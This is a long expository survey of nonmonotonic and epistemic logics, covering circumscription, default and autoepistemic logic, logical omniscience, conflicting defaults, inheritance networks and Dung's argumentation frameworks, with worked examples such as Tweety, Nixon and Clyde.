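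Priorities matter when reducing one kind of abnormality increases another. Suppose that things normally don't fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary. In one minimal model Tweety is an abnormal thing that flies, and in another Tweety is an abnormal canary that doesn't. To conclude that Tweety flies, as most people expect, we first minimise abnormality among canaries, and then minimise abnormality among things in general while keeping abnormality among canaries minimal. McCarthy called this *prioritised circumscription*. He had hoped that a single policy, minimising ab and varying everything else, would be enough for common sense, but he found a counterexample much like this one.

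Critics could complain that these choices build in the desired answer, since an author who already believes that Tweety flies can adjust the policy until the logic yields that conclusion. Drew McDermott, who had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI, published a recantation in 1986. Replying in *Logic in AI*, McCarthy (1986) conceded that he had usually prescribed a separate policy for each example. He thought this was fine for studying the mathematics, but a program would have to make such decisions itself. He wanted a standard policy, so that the conclusions would depend only on which facts the program took into account.

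Where one policy was not enough, McCarthy suggested stating policies as further knowledge, in a separate database for the program. One statement might be an instruction to minimise ab while varying Flies and Bird. He admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory, partly because adding a new kind of bird would mean revising the list. Logicians later found a way to write policies as axioms in the knowledge base.

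This reply answers part of the complaint. Other people can test an openly stated policy on cases its author never considered, and if it gives sensible answers there, it is more than a device for getting one result. But the author still needs a reason to choose one policy over another, and McCarthy acknowledged that he knew no general way to justify priorities.

### Choosing models or building beliefs

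Circumscription and default logic often agree on simple examples, but default logic builds sets of beliefs by applying rules, while circumscription selects models and accepts whatever is true in all of them. For Nixon, default logic gives two extensions, whereas circumscription gives a single set of conclusions, in which he is either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican and may or may not be a pacifist.

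The difference matters more when we don't know which default applies. Suppose an animal is either a bird or a bat, and both normally fly. In default logic we can't use either rule, because we believe neither that the animal is a bird nor that it is a bat. Under circumscription, with the animal's kind fixed and Flies varying, it is a normal bird in some minimal models and a normal bat in the others. It flies in all of them, so we conclude it flies, as most people would.

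Selecting models also lets us draw conclusions about things that nobody has named. McCarthy pointed out that a program using defaults might infer for each block that it is not on block A, yet be unable to infer that nothing is on A. Circumscription supports the general conclusion. But for the same reason, if we know of no exceptions, it also lets us conclude that every bird in the world flies, whereas Reiter's default yields this only for the birds that the theory names. If we let Ostrich vary and the facts mention no ostriches, we may even conclude that there are none. McCarthy regarded this as a defect, and suggested that varying only which ostriches are present in the situation might help.

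## Logics of knowledge and belief

A person who presumes that Tweety flies relies partly on a fact about herself, that she has heard nothing to the contrary. Reiter built this condition into the form of his rules, so it doesn't appear in any sentence of a default theory. Other logicians expressed it in the logical language, with a symbol for "I believe" or "she knows".

Such a symbol has other uses in common-sense reasoning, because people constantly plan around what they and others know. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, give the example of telephoning Smith. The caller has to know Smith's number as well as be physically able to dial it, and a caller who doesn't know the number can plan to look it up. Nearly all planning programs of the time assumed complete knowledge of the situation, so they could not represent this step.

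### Knowledge as truth in every remaining possibility

The standard treatment comes from *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. He proposed that a person's knowledge divides the ways the world might be into those compatible with what she knows and those that are not. She knows a sentence if it is true in every compatible possibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear a yard but can't see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both, or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but not the world with both animals. Both remaining worlds contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

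To state this exactly, let *w* and *w*′ be possible worlds, and write *w*R*w*′ if *w*′ is compatible with what the person knows in *w*. Then

Kφ is true in *w* exactly when φ is true in every world *w*′ such that *w*R*w*′.

Belief, written B, works the same way with its own relation. The worlds compatible with someone's beliefs need not include the actual one, so some of her beliefs may be false.

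Moving K inside a quantifier can change what a sentence means. Let N(x) mean that x is Smith's telephone number. If someone knows that Smith has a number, K∃x N(x) is true, because Smith has some number in every world she considers possible. She can call Smith only if ∃x K N(x) is true, which requires the number to be the same in all those worlds. Hintikka analysed "knowing who" in this way.

The axioms most often discussed are these.

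| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If she knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, then she knows ψ | None |
| T | Kφ → φ | What she knows is true | Every world is compatible with itself |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | If she knows φ, she knows that she knows it | If *w*R*w*′ and *w*′R*w*″, then *w*R*w*″ |
| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If she doesn't know φ, she knows that she doesn't | If *w*R*w*′ and *w*R*w*″, then *w*′R*w*″ |

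Each axiom holds throughout a class of models exactly when R meets the condition in the last column. The *rule of necessitation* completes the system: if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ. Axioms K, T and 4 give the logic S4, while K, T and 5 give the stronger logic S5, in which 4 is a theorem. Computer scientists often use S5 for knowledge. For belief they usually replace T with the weaker requirement that nobody believes a contradiction.

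### Knowing what one knows

Philosophers broadly accept T, since nobody can know something false. Axiom 4, *positive introspection*, is more doubtful. Hintikka accepted it because he thought someone who claims to know φ commits herself to maintaining it whatever else she learns. Timothy Williamson rejects it for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation. Suppose someone judging a tree by eye may be wrong by a metre, so she can know it is at least 20 metres tall only if it is at least 21. She can know that she knows this only if the tree is at least 22 metres tall. If it is 21.5 metres tall, she may know that it is at least 20 without knowing that she knows.

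Axiom 5, *negative introspection*, fails in an everyday case. A woman believes that her car is outside, but someone has stolen it. She doesn't know that the car is outside, because it isn't. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because she thinks she knows it. Zoe satisfies axiom 5 only because she has made no mistakes.

Adding belief makes the problem with axiom 5 worse. Suppose that people believe whatever they know and never hold contradictory beliefs. If someone doesn't know φ, then by axiom 5 she knows that she doesn't, and therefore believes that she doesn't, so she can't also believe that she knows φ. It follows, as Voorbraak showed in 1993, that anyone who believes she knows something does know it. If we add the plausible principle that people who believe something also believe that they know it, then every belief is knowledge, and no belief is ever false.

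Negative introspection is more reasonable for a program that can search a complete list of its own records, because the program can establish that a sentence isn't on the list. But what the program has stored is closer to belief than to knowledge.

### Logical omniscience

The other difficulty does not depend on axiom 4 or 5. Suppose ψ follows logically from φ, so φ → ψ is a theorem.

1. By necessitation, K(φ → ψ) is a theorem.
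2. By axiom K, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) is a theorem.
3. Therefore Kφ → Kψ is a theorem.

Anyone who knows φ thus knows everything that follows from it, a property called *logical omniscience*. Necessitation alone implies that everyone also knows every logical truth. Someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory would know all its theorems, and someone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Changing the conditions on R doesn't avoid this, because if ψ is true wherever φ is true, then whenever φ is true in all the remaining possibilities, ψ is too.

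Hintikka knew that people don't use the word "know" this way. He wrote early in his book that a person may fail to see that one statement entails another, particularly if the statements are complicated. He therefore read the logic as a theory of what a person's knowledge commits her to. If q follows from what she knows, she may sincerely say that she doesn't know whether q, but Hintikka called the denial of q "indefensible", since someone could talk her out of it with a long enough argument. Critics disliked the word because it implies that the denial is at fault, when the real problem is her limited ability to reason.

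That reading is useful for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a message contains enough information to identify a fault may not care whether anyone has done so. But common-sense reasoning also requires predicting what other people will do, and they act on the conclusions they have actually drawn.

### Four repairs

Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) separates the two readings. *Implicit* belief is still closed under logical consequence. An agent *explicitly* believes whatever is true in every *situation* she considers. Unlike a possible world, a situation may leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation. An agent can therefore explicitly believe p and "not p, or q" without explicitly believing q, because she may consider a situation that supports both p and its negation but contains no information about q. That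 situation supports both of her beliefs but not q. She can also fail to explicitly believe "p or not p", since a situation may leave p undecided.

However, her failures come from tolerating contradictory situations, which is an odd explanation of why someone didn't finish a calculation. She is also still omniscient with respect to a weaker logic. Whenever she believes p, for instance, she believes "p or q" for every q in the language, including those she has never considered.

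Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1987 that people explicitly know φ when they implicitly know it and are *aware* of it. A person can be aware of a set of axioms but not of a distant theorem, so she can know the axioms explicitly and the theorem only implicitly. This also represents people who have never thought of something, which the standard logic can't do. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) discusses a proof of this limitation by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. They assume that someone unaware of φ neither knows φ nor knows that she doesn't know it, that she is also unaware of being unaware of φ, and that nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular φ. If Ann is unaware of φ, she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of φ. But it is always true that she doesn't know she is unaware of φ, and necessitation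 implies that she knows whatever is always true. This is a contradiction, so under these assumptions the standard logic implies that nobody is unaware of anything.

Awareness logic avoids logical omniscience for explicit knowledge because necessitation applies only to implicit knowledge. However, the modeller has to specify the set of sentences each person is aware of, and if any set is allowed, the logic implies little about explicit knowledge.

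Another repair, which Hintikka adopted in the 1970s, allows *impossible worlds*. Someone who hasn't noticed that her assumptions conflict may still consider a world in which they are all true. If a theorem is false in one of these worlds, she doesn't know it. *Epistemic Logics* explains that it is difficult to decide how to restrict the impossible worlds. If they obey a weaker logic, people are omniscient about that logic instead, and if they obey none, anybody may know the premises of the most trivial argument without knowing its conclusion. The chapter also considers a dynamic alternative, in which a person's knowledge grows towards closure under consequence as she thinks, but is not closed at any moment.

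Kurt Konolige's *deduction model*, which Moore and colleagues summarise, describes an agent by an initial list of beliefs and a set of inference rules that may be incomplete, rather than by possible worlds. A model of a schoolchild could include only the rules of arithmetic she has learned. This represents limits on reasoning more directly than the other three repairs do, but the modeller has to find out which rules the child has.

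*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four approaches to logical omniscience, including awareness and impossible worlds. All four can represent every state of knowledge in some settings, but they differ in others, especially when probabilities are involved. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) argues that both of Hintikka's answers to the problem fail. It also finds that Max Cresswell's rival proposal, once amended, becomes a theory of the sentences people accept, a kind of theory that defenders of possible worlds usually criticise.

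Each repair makes the logic fit people better by making it predict less. That is a loss, because we rely on others to draw obvious conclusions. Someone who tells a colleague that the meeting is now on Tuesday expects him to realise that it is no longer on Monday. A useful theory would predict that inference without also predicting that anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out its solution. None of these logics separates the two cases unless the modeller specifies where the boundary lies.

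### She thinks that he thinks

With a separate operator for each person, the same logic can represent what people know about each other. Suppose that Ann and Bob both know p, but Bob doesn't know that Ann knows it. Representing this takes three worlds. In the first, the actual world, p is true and Ann knows it. Bob can't distinguish this from a second world, in which p is true but Ann doesn't know it because she can't rule out a third world, in which p is false. The first two worlds must be separate even though they differ only in what Ann knows. Deeper nesting takes more worlds, and no fixed number is enough for every pattern of nested knowledge.

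People can follow only a limited number of nested beliefs, although the logics allow any number. In *Theory-of-Mind Deficits and Causal Attributions* (1998), Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall read people short stories about social situations, then asked about the characters' thoughts and, as a comparison, about the facts. People did well on questions with up to four levels of thoughts about thoughts but made many more mistakes at five, without a matching decline in their memory for the facts. Part of the difficulty may have been the wording, since such questions are also hard to parse. O'Grady and colleagues tested this in *The Ease and Extent of Recursive Mindreading* (2015), using both acted and narrated stories. People could follow at least seven levels in both versions, and the acted version seemed easier.

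Following a story is easier than using nested beliefs to make a choice. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked students to choose a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out, the best choice is 22, and players who repeat this reasoning without limit, and expect each other to do the same, all choose 0. The average in the first round was about 37, which suggests that most players reasoned one or two steps ahead. The experiment doesn't show that they couldn't reason further, since a player who expects others to stop early shouldn't choose 0 either.

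These limits cause trouble for *common knowledge*, which requires that everyone knows p, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. David Lewis argued that conventions depend on it: drivers rely on a red light only because they know that other drivers know what it means, and know that they know it. Drivers don't run through an infinite list, and the logic doesn't need one either, because it defines common knowledge in a single step, as truth in every world reachable by any chain of the agents' relations. People may do something similar when they treat a fact as public without counting levels, so a limit of five or seven levels doesn't show that they lack the concept.

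### A logic of "consistent"

Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle used an operator of the same family for reasoning about one's own ignorance. In McDermott and Doyle, *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, they aimed to model the beliefs of a process that has to make predictions from incomplete information and revise them later. They added an operator M, meaning "it is consistent to assume that", to first-order logic, and wrote "birds fly" as

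∀x (Bird(x) ∧ M Flies(x) → Flies(x))

Because this default is a sentence and not a rule of inference, a reasoner can argue for it, or come to believe it on condition that something else is true. Reiter's defaults are rules of inference, so a reasoner can't do either with them.

The logic needs only one nonmonotonic principle: accept MP if ¬P is not derivable. As with Reiter's extensions, "derivable" has to refer to the final set of beliefs. For a set of premises A, an acceptable final set T, which they called a *fixed point*, satisfies

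T = Cn(A ∪ {MP : ¬P is not in T})

The flaw appears if we take MC and ¬C as premises. They conflict under the intended reading, since C can't be consistent with beliefs that include its negation, yet they have a consistent fixed point. The definition adds MP when ¬P is absent from T but adds nothing when ¬P is present, so no sentence in T contradicts MC. For a similar reason, MC does not follow from M(C ∧ D), even though beliefs consistent with a conjunction are consistent with each of its parts.

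In 1982 McDermott tried to tie the operator M more closely to consistency by adding the axioms of established modal logics. He used its dual, L, where LP abbreviates ¬M¬P, and allowed the inference from P to LP. He found that nonmonotonic S5 has exactly the same theorems as ordinary S5, and so is monotonic. S5 had seemed the natural choice because it includes both positive and negative introspection.

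Tweety shows why. Suppose that we know only that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly in the sense above, and let P be "Tweety doesn't fly". We can build a fixed point that contains P:

1. Guess a consistent T that contains P, and therefore LP.
2. Since ¬LP is not in T, the definition adds ¬L¬LP.
3. Axiom 5, ¬LP → L¬LP, is equivalent to ¬L¬LP → LP, so we obtain LP.
4. Axiom T, LP → P, then gives P.

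Guessing that Tweety can't fly leads to a fixed point that contains the guess, even though nothing in the premises suggests it. In another fixed point, Tweety flies. McDermott and Doyle counted a sentence as a theorem only if it belongs to every fixed point, so we can't conclude whether Tweety flies. The same construction works for any sentence that the premises don't rule out, and it blocks every conclusion that depends on the absence of a belief.

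McDermott suggested replacing S5 with the weaker S4. Robert Moore, of SRI International, thought that this removed the wrong axiom. If L means "I believe", then axiom T is the premise that one's beliefs are always true, and an agent who assumes she is infallible can justify believing almost anything. McDermott had kept T because he thought of L as provability and saw no other way to connect it with truth, but Moore replied that a logic of belief doesn't need that connection.

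### Autoepistemic logic

Moore's replacement, *autoepistemic logic*, models an ideal agent who draws conclusions from what it does and does not believe. His example was how he knew that he had no older brother. He couldn't remember his parents telling him so, and he hadn't worked it out from other evidence. He believed that if he had an older brother he would know about it, and since he knew of none, he concluded that he had none.

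He took L, "I believe that", as the basic operator. LP is true of an agent exactly when P is among the agent's beliefs, whether or not P is true. Following an unpublished note by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, he called a set of beliefs T *stable* if it meets three conditions:

1. T contains every consequence of its members in ordinary propositional logic.
2. For every sentence P that T contains, it also contains LP.
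3. For every sentence P that T lacks, it contains ¬LP.

An agent with stable beliefs has nothing left to conclude by reflecting on them. But stability doesn't prevent the agent from believing things for no reason, so the beliefs also have to be *grounded* in the premises. A *stable expansion* of a set of premises A is a set T such that

T = Cn(A ∪ {LP : P is in T} ∪ {¬LP : P is not in T})

In this definition Cn treats each sentence of the form LP as atomic. Once we translate M into L, McDermott and Doyle's definition differs only in omitting the set {LP : P is in T}. As Moore put it, their agents therefore know everything about what they don't believe but may know nothing about what they do believe. Restoring the set removes the flaw, because if ¬C is in T then so is L¬C, which contradicts MC.

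We can find the stable expansions of a simple theory by guessing whether the agent believes P and checking whether the premises, together with the guess, lead to the same answer.

| Premise | Guess that P is not believed | Guess that P is believed | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → LP | ¬LP gives ¬P, so the guess succeeds | LP doesn't give P, so the guess fails | One |
| ¬LP → P | ¬LP gives P, so the guess fails | LP doesn't give P, so the guess fails | None |
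| LP → P | ¬LP doesn't give P, so the guess succeeds | LP gives P, so the guess succeeds | Two |

If P is "I have an older brother", Moore's premise that he would know about such a brother is P → LP. The only expansion contains ¬P, so he concludes that he has no older brother. If a parent then tells him that he has one, we add P as a premise, and the only expansion now contains P and LP instead of ¬P.

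The premise ¬LP → P has no stable expansion. An agent who doesn't believe P must conclude it, but once she believes it, the premise no longer gives her a reason to. Adding this premise to any unrelated theory leaves that theory without an acceptable set of beliefs, as does adding Reiter's default ⊤ : a / ¬a.

Given the premise LP → P, the agent may believe P only because she believes that she believes it. Suppose P is "this treatment will relieve my pain" and the treatment is a placebo that works for those who believe in it. A patient who believes it will work is then right, and one who doesn't has no reason to start believing it. Moore accepted both of these expansions, since the premise guarantees that the belief is true if she holds it. This is less attractive when the premise expresses mere confidence, as when someone reasons that her impressions of strangers are never wrong. She could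 then adopt any impression she liked and cite having it as her evidence.

Moore justified his definition by proving two results. A belief set T is grounded in premises A exactly when, given that T is what the agent believes, everything in T must be true if the premises are true. T is stable exactly when it contains everything that is true in all the circumstances in which all of the agent's beliefs are true. Stable expansions therefore contain neither too much nor too little for an ideal reasoner. Moore knew that no finite agent could reason this way. He described the logic as a *competence model*, an ideal that real agents should approach as they gain time and memory. Hintikka had answered the problem of logical omniscience in the same way.

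For every P, the ideal agent also believes that if it believes P, then P is true. This is because every stable set contains LP → P: if P is in the set, LP → P follows from it, and if P is not, then ¬LP is in the set and LP → P follows from that. The harm in nonmonotonic S5 came from using LP → P as a premise, before anything had established it. But David Israel, Moore's colleague at SRI, thought that a logic of belief should not include it even as a conclusion. An author who stands by every sentence in a book can reasonably admit in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Israel proposed a weaker axiom, that someone who believes P doesn't believe that she doesn't believe it. This rules out one kind of mistake about her own beliefs without requiring her to know all of them.

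Some theories have several expansions because their premises allow alternative sets of beliefs. Given ¬LP → Q and ¬LQ → P, the agent may believe P or believe Q, but not both. Moore observed that the agent has two acceptable sets of beliefs and will settle on one, while an observer who knows only the premises, and that the agent is ideally rational, can be sure only of what the two sets have in common. On this reading, sceptical inference describes what an observer can predict about the agent rather than what the agent should believe.

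Moore later gave the logic a semantics based on possible worlds. A stable set consists of every sentence that is true in all the worlds of some set, where LP is true if P is true in all of those worlds. With two atomic sentences, P and Q, there are only four worlds and 15 non-empty sets of them, so we can check every candidate by hand. With five, there are 32 worlds and more than four billion sets.

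### Is a default a statement about ignorance?

Moore thought that McDermott and Doyle had confused two kinds of reasoning. In *default* reasoning, we draw a plausible conclusion from inconclusive evidence. Someone who knows that Moore graduated from MIT, and believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons, may guess that he is an eldest son. The guess may be wrong even if its premises are true. In *autoepistemic* reasoning, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Moore concludes that he has no older brother because he knows of none and would know if he had one. If he does have an older brother he has never heard of, then the premise that he would know was false.

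Default and autoepistemic reasoning are both nonmonotonic, but for different reasons. A default conclusion is tentative, so better evidence may overturn it. An autoepistemic conclusion can change because the meaning of "I believe", like that of "here", depends on who is speaking and when. If Moore learns that he has a brother, ¬LP ("I do not believe that I have a brother") is no longer true of him, so the argument that used it no longer applies.

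On this view, McDermott and Doyle's sentence about birds means that the reasoner can infer of every flightless bird that it can't fly. Nobody believes this, and it is a different claim from "most birds fly". In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński extend the criticism to Reiter, who also paraphrased "most birds can fly" as a rule about what to infer in the absence of contrary information. They show that either statement can be true without the other. If 95 per cent of birds fly but the reasoner hasn't heard about one flightless bird, the statement about most birds is true and the autoepistemic one is false. If few birds fly but the reasoner has a complete list of those that don't, the reverse holds.

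They also give cases where the two lead to different conclusions. Most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and nobody is both Swedish and Japanese. We learn that Boris is one or the other and that he has black hair. We can reasonably guess that he is Japanese, but a rule for inferring hair colour from nationality doesn't work in reverse, so an author who wants that conclusion has to write another rule.

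The distinction is sound, but autoepistemic logic can still be useful for defaults. A person who acts on "birds fly" is often willing to behave as if she would have heard about any exception that mattered. Moore allowed that the two kinds of reasoning can be combined, as when someone believes that she knows about most of the birds that can't fly. However, a logic that is correct for one kind is not automatically correct for the other.

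### Translating between the two logics

Despite their different purposes, the two logics are closely related. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, translated Reiter's defaults into Moore's language. The default A : B / C becomes

LA ∧ ¬L¬B → C

that is, if I believe A and don't believe that B is false, then C is true. The certain sentences in W stay as they are. For Tweety, the translation gives one stable expansion, in which Tweety flies, just as Reiter's logic gives one extension.

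The match fails for beliefs that support themselves. An example is the default P : P / P with an empty W. Reiter's logic requires us to derive the prerequisite P before we can use the default. Nothing else yields P, so the only extension leaves P open. The translation, LP ∧ ¬L¬P → P, has one stable expansion that leaves P open and another that contains P, because the agent can satisfy LP by believing P. Konolige therefore used a stricter kind of expansion, *strongly grounded* expansions, which excludes such beliefs. He had already reported in Konolige (1987), *On the Relation Between Default Theories and Autoepistemic Logic*, the more surprising result that every set of autoepistemic sentences can also be translated into an equivalent default theory.

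Gottlob (1993), in *The Power of Beliefs or Translating Default Logic into Standard Autoepistemic Logic*, asked whether default logic could be translated into Moore's original logic, without the stricter expansions. He found an efficient translation for theories without variables, but proved that no translation can be *modular*. A modular translation translates each part of a theory separately, so adding a fact leaves the existing translation unchanged. Without modularity, someone who adds one fact to a large theory may have to translate all of it again. Gottlob also concluded that Moore's logic is strictly more expressive than default logic.

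Although Moore's autoepistemic logic is more expressive than Reiter's logic, Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter's better captures Moore's own ideas about reasoning from ignorance. The strongest reason to agree with them is that Moore's logic, unlike Reiter's, allows beliefs that support themselves, and few people would accept "because I believe it" as the only reason for a belief about the outside world. The rule systems that later became practical, known as stable models, also exclude such beliefs, although their inventors arrived at them partly through autoepistemic logic.

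## When defaults conflict

When two defaults conflict, none of the logics described so far gives a definite answer by itself. This matters because conflicts are common in a large collection of defaults.

Doyle's *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (1988) gives two rules that most Americans would accept, that accountants are mild mannered and that Hell's Angels are rough mannered. Bill is an accountant and Spike is a Hell's Angel, so we conclude that Bill is mild and Spike is rough. Then we learn that "Spike" is Bill's nickname, and the rules give opposite conclusions about the same man. The conflict comes from this new fact and not from a fault in either rule, so nobody could have found it by reading the rules. Everyone belongs to many classes, and a person writing a rule about one class can't consider how membership in others might make someone unusual. Doyle thinks such conflicts are unavoidable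 in practice, especially when a database pools the knowledge of several experts.

Checking the rules in pairs would also miss some conflicts. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, any given ticket will almost certainly lose, so by default we conclude that it will. Any two of these conclusions are compatible, but all million together contradict the fact that one ticket will win. Pollock calls this *collective defeat* and holds that we should accept none of the conclusions. He says the same about two reliable people who come in from outside and disagree about whether it is raining.

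### The penguin case

To put the penguin into default logic, let W contain Penguin(Tweety) and ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x)), and let the defaults be

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)
Penguin(x) : ¬Flies(x) / ¬Flies(x)

W entails Bird(Tweety), so both prerequisites hold. Two of the four candidate belief sets pass Reiter's test:

- Guess Cn(W ∪ {Flies(Tweety)}). The guess contradicts the justification of the penguin default, which drops out. The bird default remains and yields Flies(Tweety), so the result equals the guess.
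- Guess Cn(W ∪ {¬Flies(Tweety)}). Now the bird default drops out, and the penguin default yields ¬Flies(Tweety). The result again equals the guess.

The other two candidates fail as they did in the Nixon diamond. The theory therefore has two extensions, and in one of them Tweety, a penguin, flies. A sceptical reasoner can't conclude that Tweety is flightless, even though she has a default rule that penguins don't fly.

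The theory about Tweety differs from the Nixon diamond because every penguin is a bird, while Quakers and Republicans merely overlap. Reiter's definition does not use this difference. *Specificity* is the principle that a default about a narrower class overrides one about a wider class. It is reasonable because the rule about penguins uses everything we know about Tweety, while the rule about birds leaves out the fact that Tweety is a penguin.

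The principle is less secure when most, but not all, members of the narrower class belong to the wider one. High-school dropouts are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs, but dropouts usually don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *strong* specificity, which applies only when the wider class contains all of the narrower one, as birds include all penguins, from *weak* specificity, which also lets the rule about dropouts override the rule about adults. Theorists also disagree about whether to infer that an exceptional bird has the other usual properties of birds, such as wings (the drowning problem).

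### Writing exceptions into the rules

In 1981 Raymond Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo studied interactions of this kind and proposed naming the exception in the justification of the more general rule:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

If Tweety is a penguin, W contradicts this justification, so the default doesn't apply, and Tweety doesn't fly in the only remaining extension. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the default applies. Defaults of this form, A : B ∧ C / B, are called *semi-normal*.

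Unlike normal theories, semi-normal ones may have no extension. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol usually come to parties, except that Ann stays away if Bob comes, Bob stays away if Carol comes, and Carol stays away if Ann comes:

⊤ : Ann ∧ ¬Bob / Ann
⊤ : Bob ∧ ¬Carol / Bob
⊤ : Carol ∧ ¬Ann / Carol

If we guess that only Ann comes, Bob's default also applies, so we derive that both come. If we guess that Ann and Bob come, Ann's default no longer applies, and we derive only Bob. If we guess that nobody comes, we derive all three, and if we guess all three, we derive nobody. The remaining guesses fail in the same way, so the defaults have no extension, although each exception is sensible by itself.

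Exceptions make default rules hard to maintain. Someone who adds the rule that emus don't fly has to find the rule that birds fly and edit it. With McCarthy's abnormality predicate, they can instead add a separate sentence that makes emus abnormal in the relevant aspect, but they still have to know that the older rule exists and which aspect it uses.

### Inheritance networks

Some programs of the 1970s, such as FRL and NETL, stored classes as nodes in a network and joined them with "is a" links. Members inherited the properties of their class unless an exception intervened. When two paths through the network led to conflicting conclusions, a program could follow the shorter one, on the assumption that a nearer class is more specific.

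Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, explain why preferring the shorter path fails. Clyde is a royal elephant, and royal elephants are elephants. Elephants are grey, but royal elephants are not. The path from Clyde to "not grey" has two links and the path to "grey" has three, so the program gives the right answer. If someone adds a direct link from Clyde to "elephant", there is also a two-link path to "grey", and the paths tie. The program can then no longer conclude that Clyde is not grey, even though the new link is true and could already be inferred from the others.

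David Touretzky's solution was to compare the positions of the classes instead of the lengths of the paths. "Royal elephant" lies between Clyde and "elephant", so it overrides "elephant" even if Clyde is also linked directly to "elephant". But if Clyde is also an African elephant, there is a path to "grey" through "African elephant" that doesn't pass through "royal elephant", and Touretzky's original rule leaves Clyde's colour ambiguous. Erik Sandewall objected that Clyde is plainly not grey, since African elephants are grey only because they are elephants, and he proposed a more permissive rule.

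Touretzky and colleagues answered with a network of the same shape. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically don't. Under Sandewall's rule George doesn't drink beer, but we are much less sure of this than we are about Clyde, because marines may drink more than other men. The most useful fact would be how many marines drink beer, which the network doesn't include. If our intuitions about both Clyde and George are right, no rule based only on the arrangement of the links can be correct.

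Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best approach. According to Doyle, the designers of some systems had already given up on a general mechanism and let users program their own.

### Ranking the defaults

An author can also state which defaults take priority. Applying normal defaults in different orders can produce different extensions, so a ranking can select among them. If the penguin default comes before the bird default, we get only the extension in which Tweety doesn't fly. Rankings can also express considerations other than specificity, such as greater trust in one source than another, or the legal principles that higher laws prevail over lower ones and later laws over earlier ones.

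However, a ranking of rules doesn't determine how to rank chains of rules. John Horty illustrated this with three standing orders. A captain orders the heating on in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, orders the window kept shut in winter. A colonel, who outranks both, orders the window opened whenever the heating is on.

It is winter, and the heating is off. The obvious procedure is for the soldier to follow the highest-ranking order whose condition currently holds. The colonel's order to open the window when the heating is on doesn't apply yet, so the soldier shuts the window, then turns on the heating, and ends up disobeying the colonel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three reactions to puzzles of this form. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject the procedure and conclude that the heating should be on and the window open. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub think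 the rules are incoherent. Horty holds that the orders make sense and agrees with Brewka and Eiter's answer.

Pollock's *weakest link principle* gives the opposite result. It ranks a chain by its weakest step, and the chain leading to an open window depends on the captain's order, which is weaker than the major's. The soldier could also leave the heating off, which would disobey only the captain. Default logic excludes that solution because an extension must use every default that applies.

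### Arguments and their defeaters

Pollock approached conflict through the arguments behind the conclusions. Suppose we have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells us that some are not. His statement is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to deny the conclusion. Next, Simon, whom we consider reliable, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. This removes our reason for believing Herbert, but it gives us no reason to think he is wrong, since he may be right by accident. Pollock calls Simon's remark an *undercutting defeater*, because it attacks the step from a reason to a conclusion. Once it has defeated Herbert's argument, our original argument is acceptable again, a result called *reinstatement*.

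Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored the content of arguments and kept only the question of which attack which. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with an attack relation between them. For a set S of arguments:

- S is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S *defends* an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it.
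- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

We build the *grounded extension* of a finite framework by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding the arguments they defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

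Let *a* be the argument that all swans are white, *b* Herbert's argument that they are not, and *c* Simon's argument against trusting Herbert. Rebuttal works in both directions and undercutting in only one, so the graph is

*a* ⇄ *b* ← *c*

Nothing attacks *c*, so we accept it. Only *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*, so *c* defends *a* and we accept *a* too. We can't accept *b*, because nothing we have accepted defends it against *c*. The grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}, which is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. If Simon had said nothing, *a* and *b* would attack each other. There would be two preferred extensions, {*a*} and {*b*}, and the grounded extension would be empty, as it is for Nixon.

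Dung proved that Reiter's extensions correspond exactly to the stable extensions of a suitable framework, and that a version of Pollock's theory yields the grounded extension whenever each argument has finitely many attackers. Systems that had looked unrelated could therefore be compared by what they count as an argument and which sets of arguments they accept.

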